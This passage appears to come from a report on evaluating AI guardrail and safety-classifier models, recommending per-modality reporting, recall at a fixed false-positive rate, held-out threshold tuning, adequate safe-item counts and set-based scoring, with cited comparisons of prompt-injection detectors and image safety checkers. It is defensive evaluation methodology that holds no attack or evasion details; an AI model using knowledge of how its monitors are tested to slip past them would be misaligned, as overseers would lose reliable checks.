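Testers should report results separately for each modality and each combination of modalities, and separate prompts from responses. If they also want a single average, they should state the weights and list every score behind it. They should run all the guards themselves on identical items, use each guard's own prompt format, and report how many outputs they couldn't interpret.

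The main figure should be recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. *Gate AI* (2026), which collected published results for prompt-injection detectors, found that F1 and recall were reported most often and the false-positive rate least. Testers should set the threshold on one group of safe items and check it on another, since a threshold chosen on the test items will look better than it is. Both groups need to be large. If a guard flags none of 300 safe items, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe items with no false alarms.

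Benchmarks for combined risks should group items into sets, like the quartets of He and colleagues, and count a set as correct only if every verdict in it is right. A guard that flags everything then scores zero, provided each set includes a safe pair. The same scoring suits degraded inputs, with a harmful and a harmless item tested before and after each change.

As a last step, an operator can test guardrail models on a small sample of its own traffic. To choose a safety checker, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three candidates against two people's labels for 400 AI-generated images. The candidates agreed with the people on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images.
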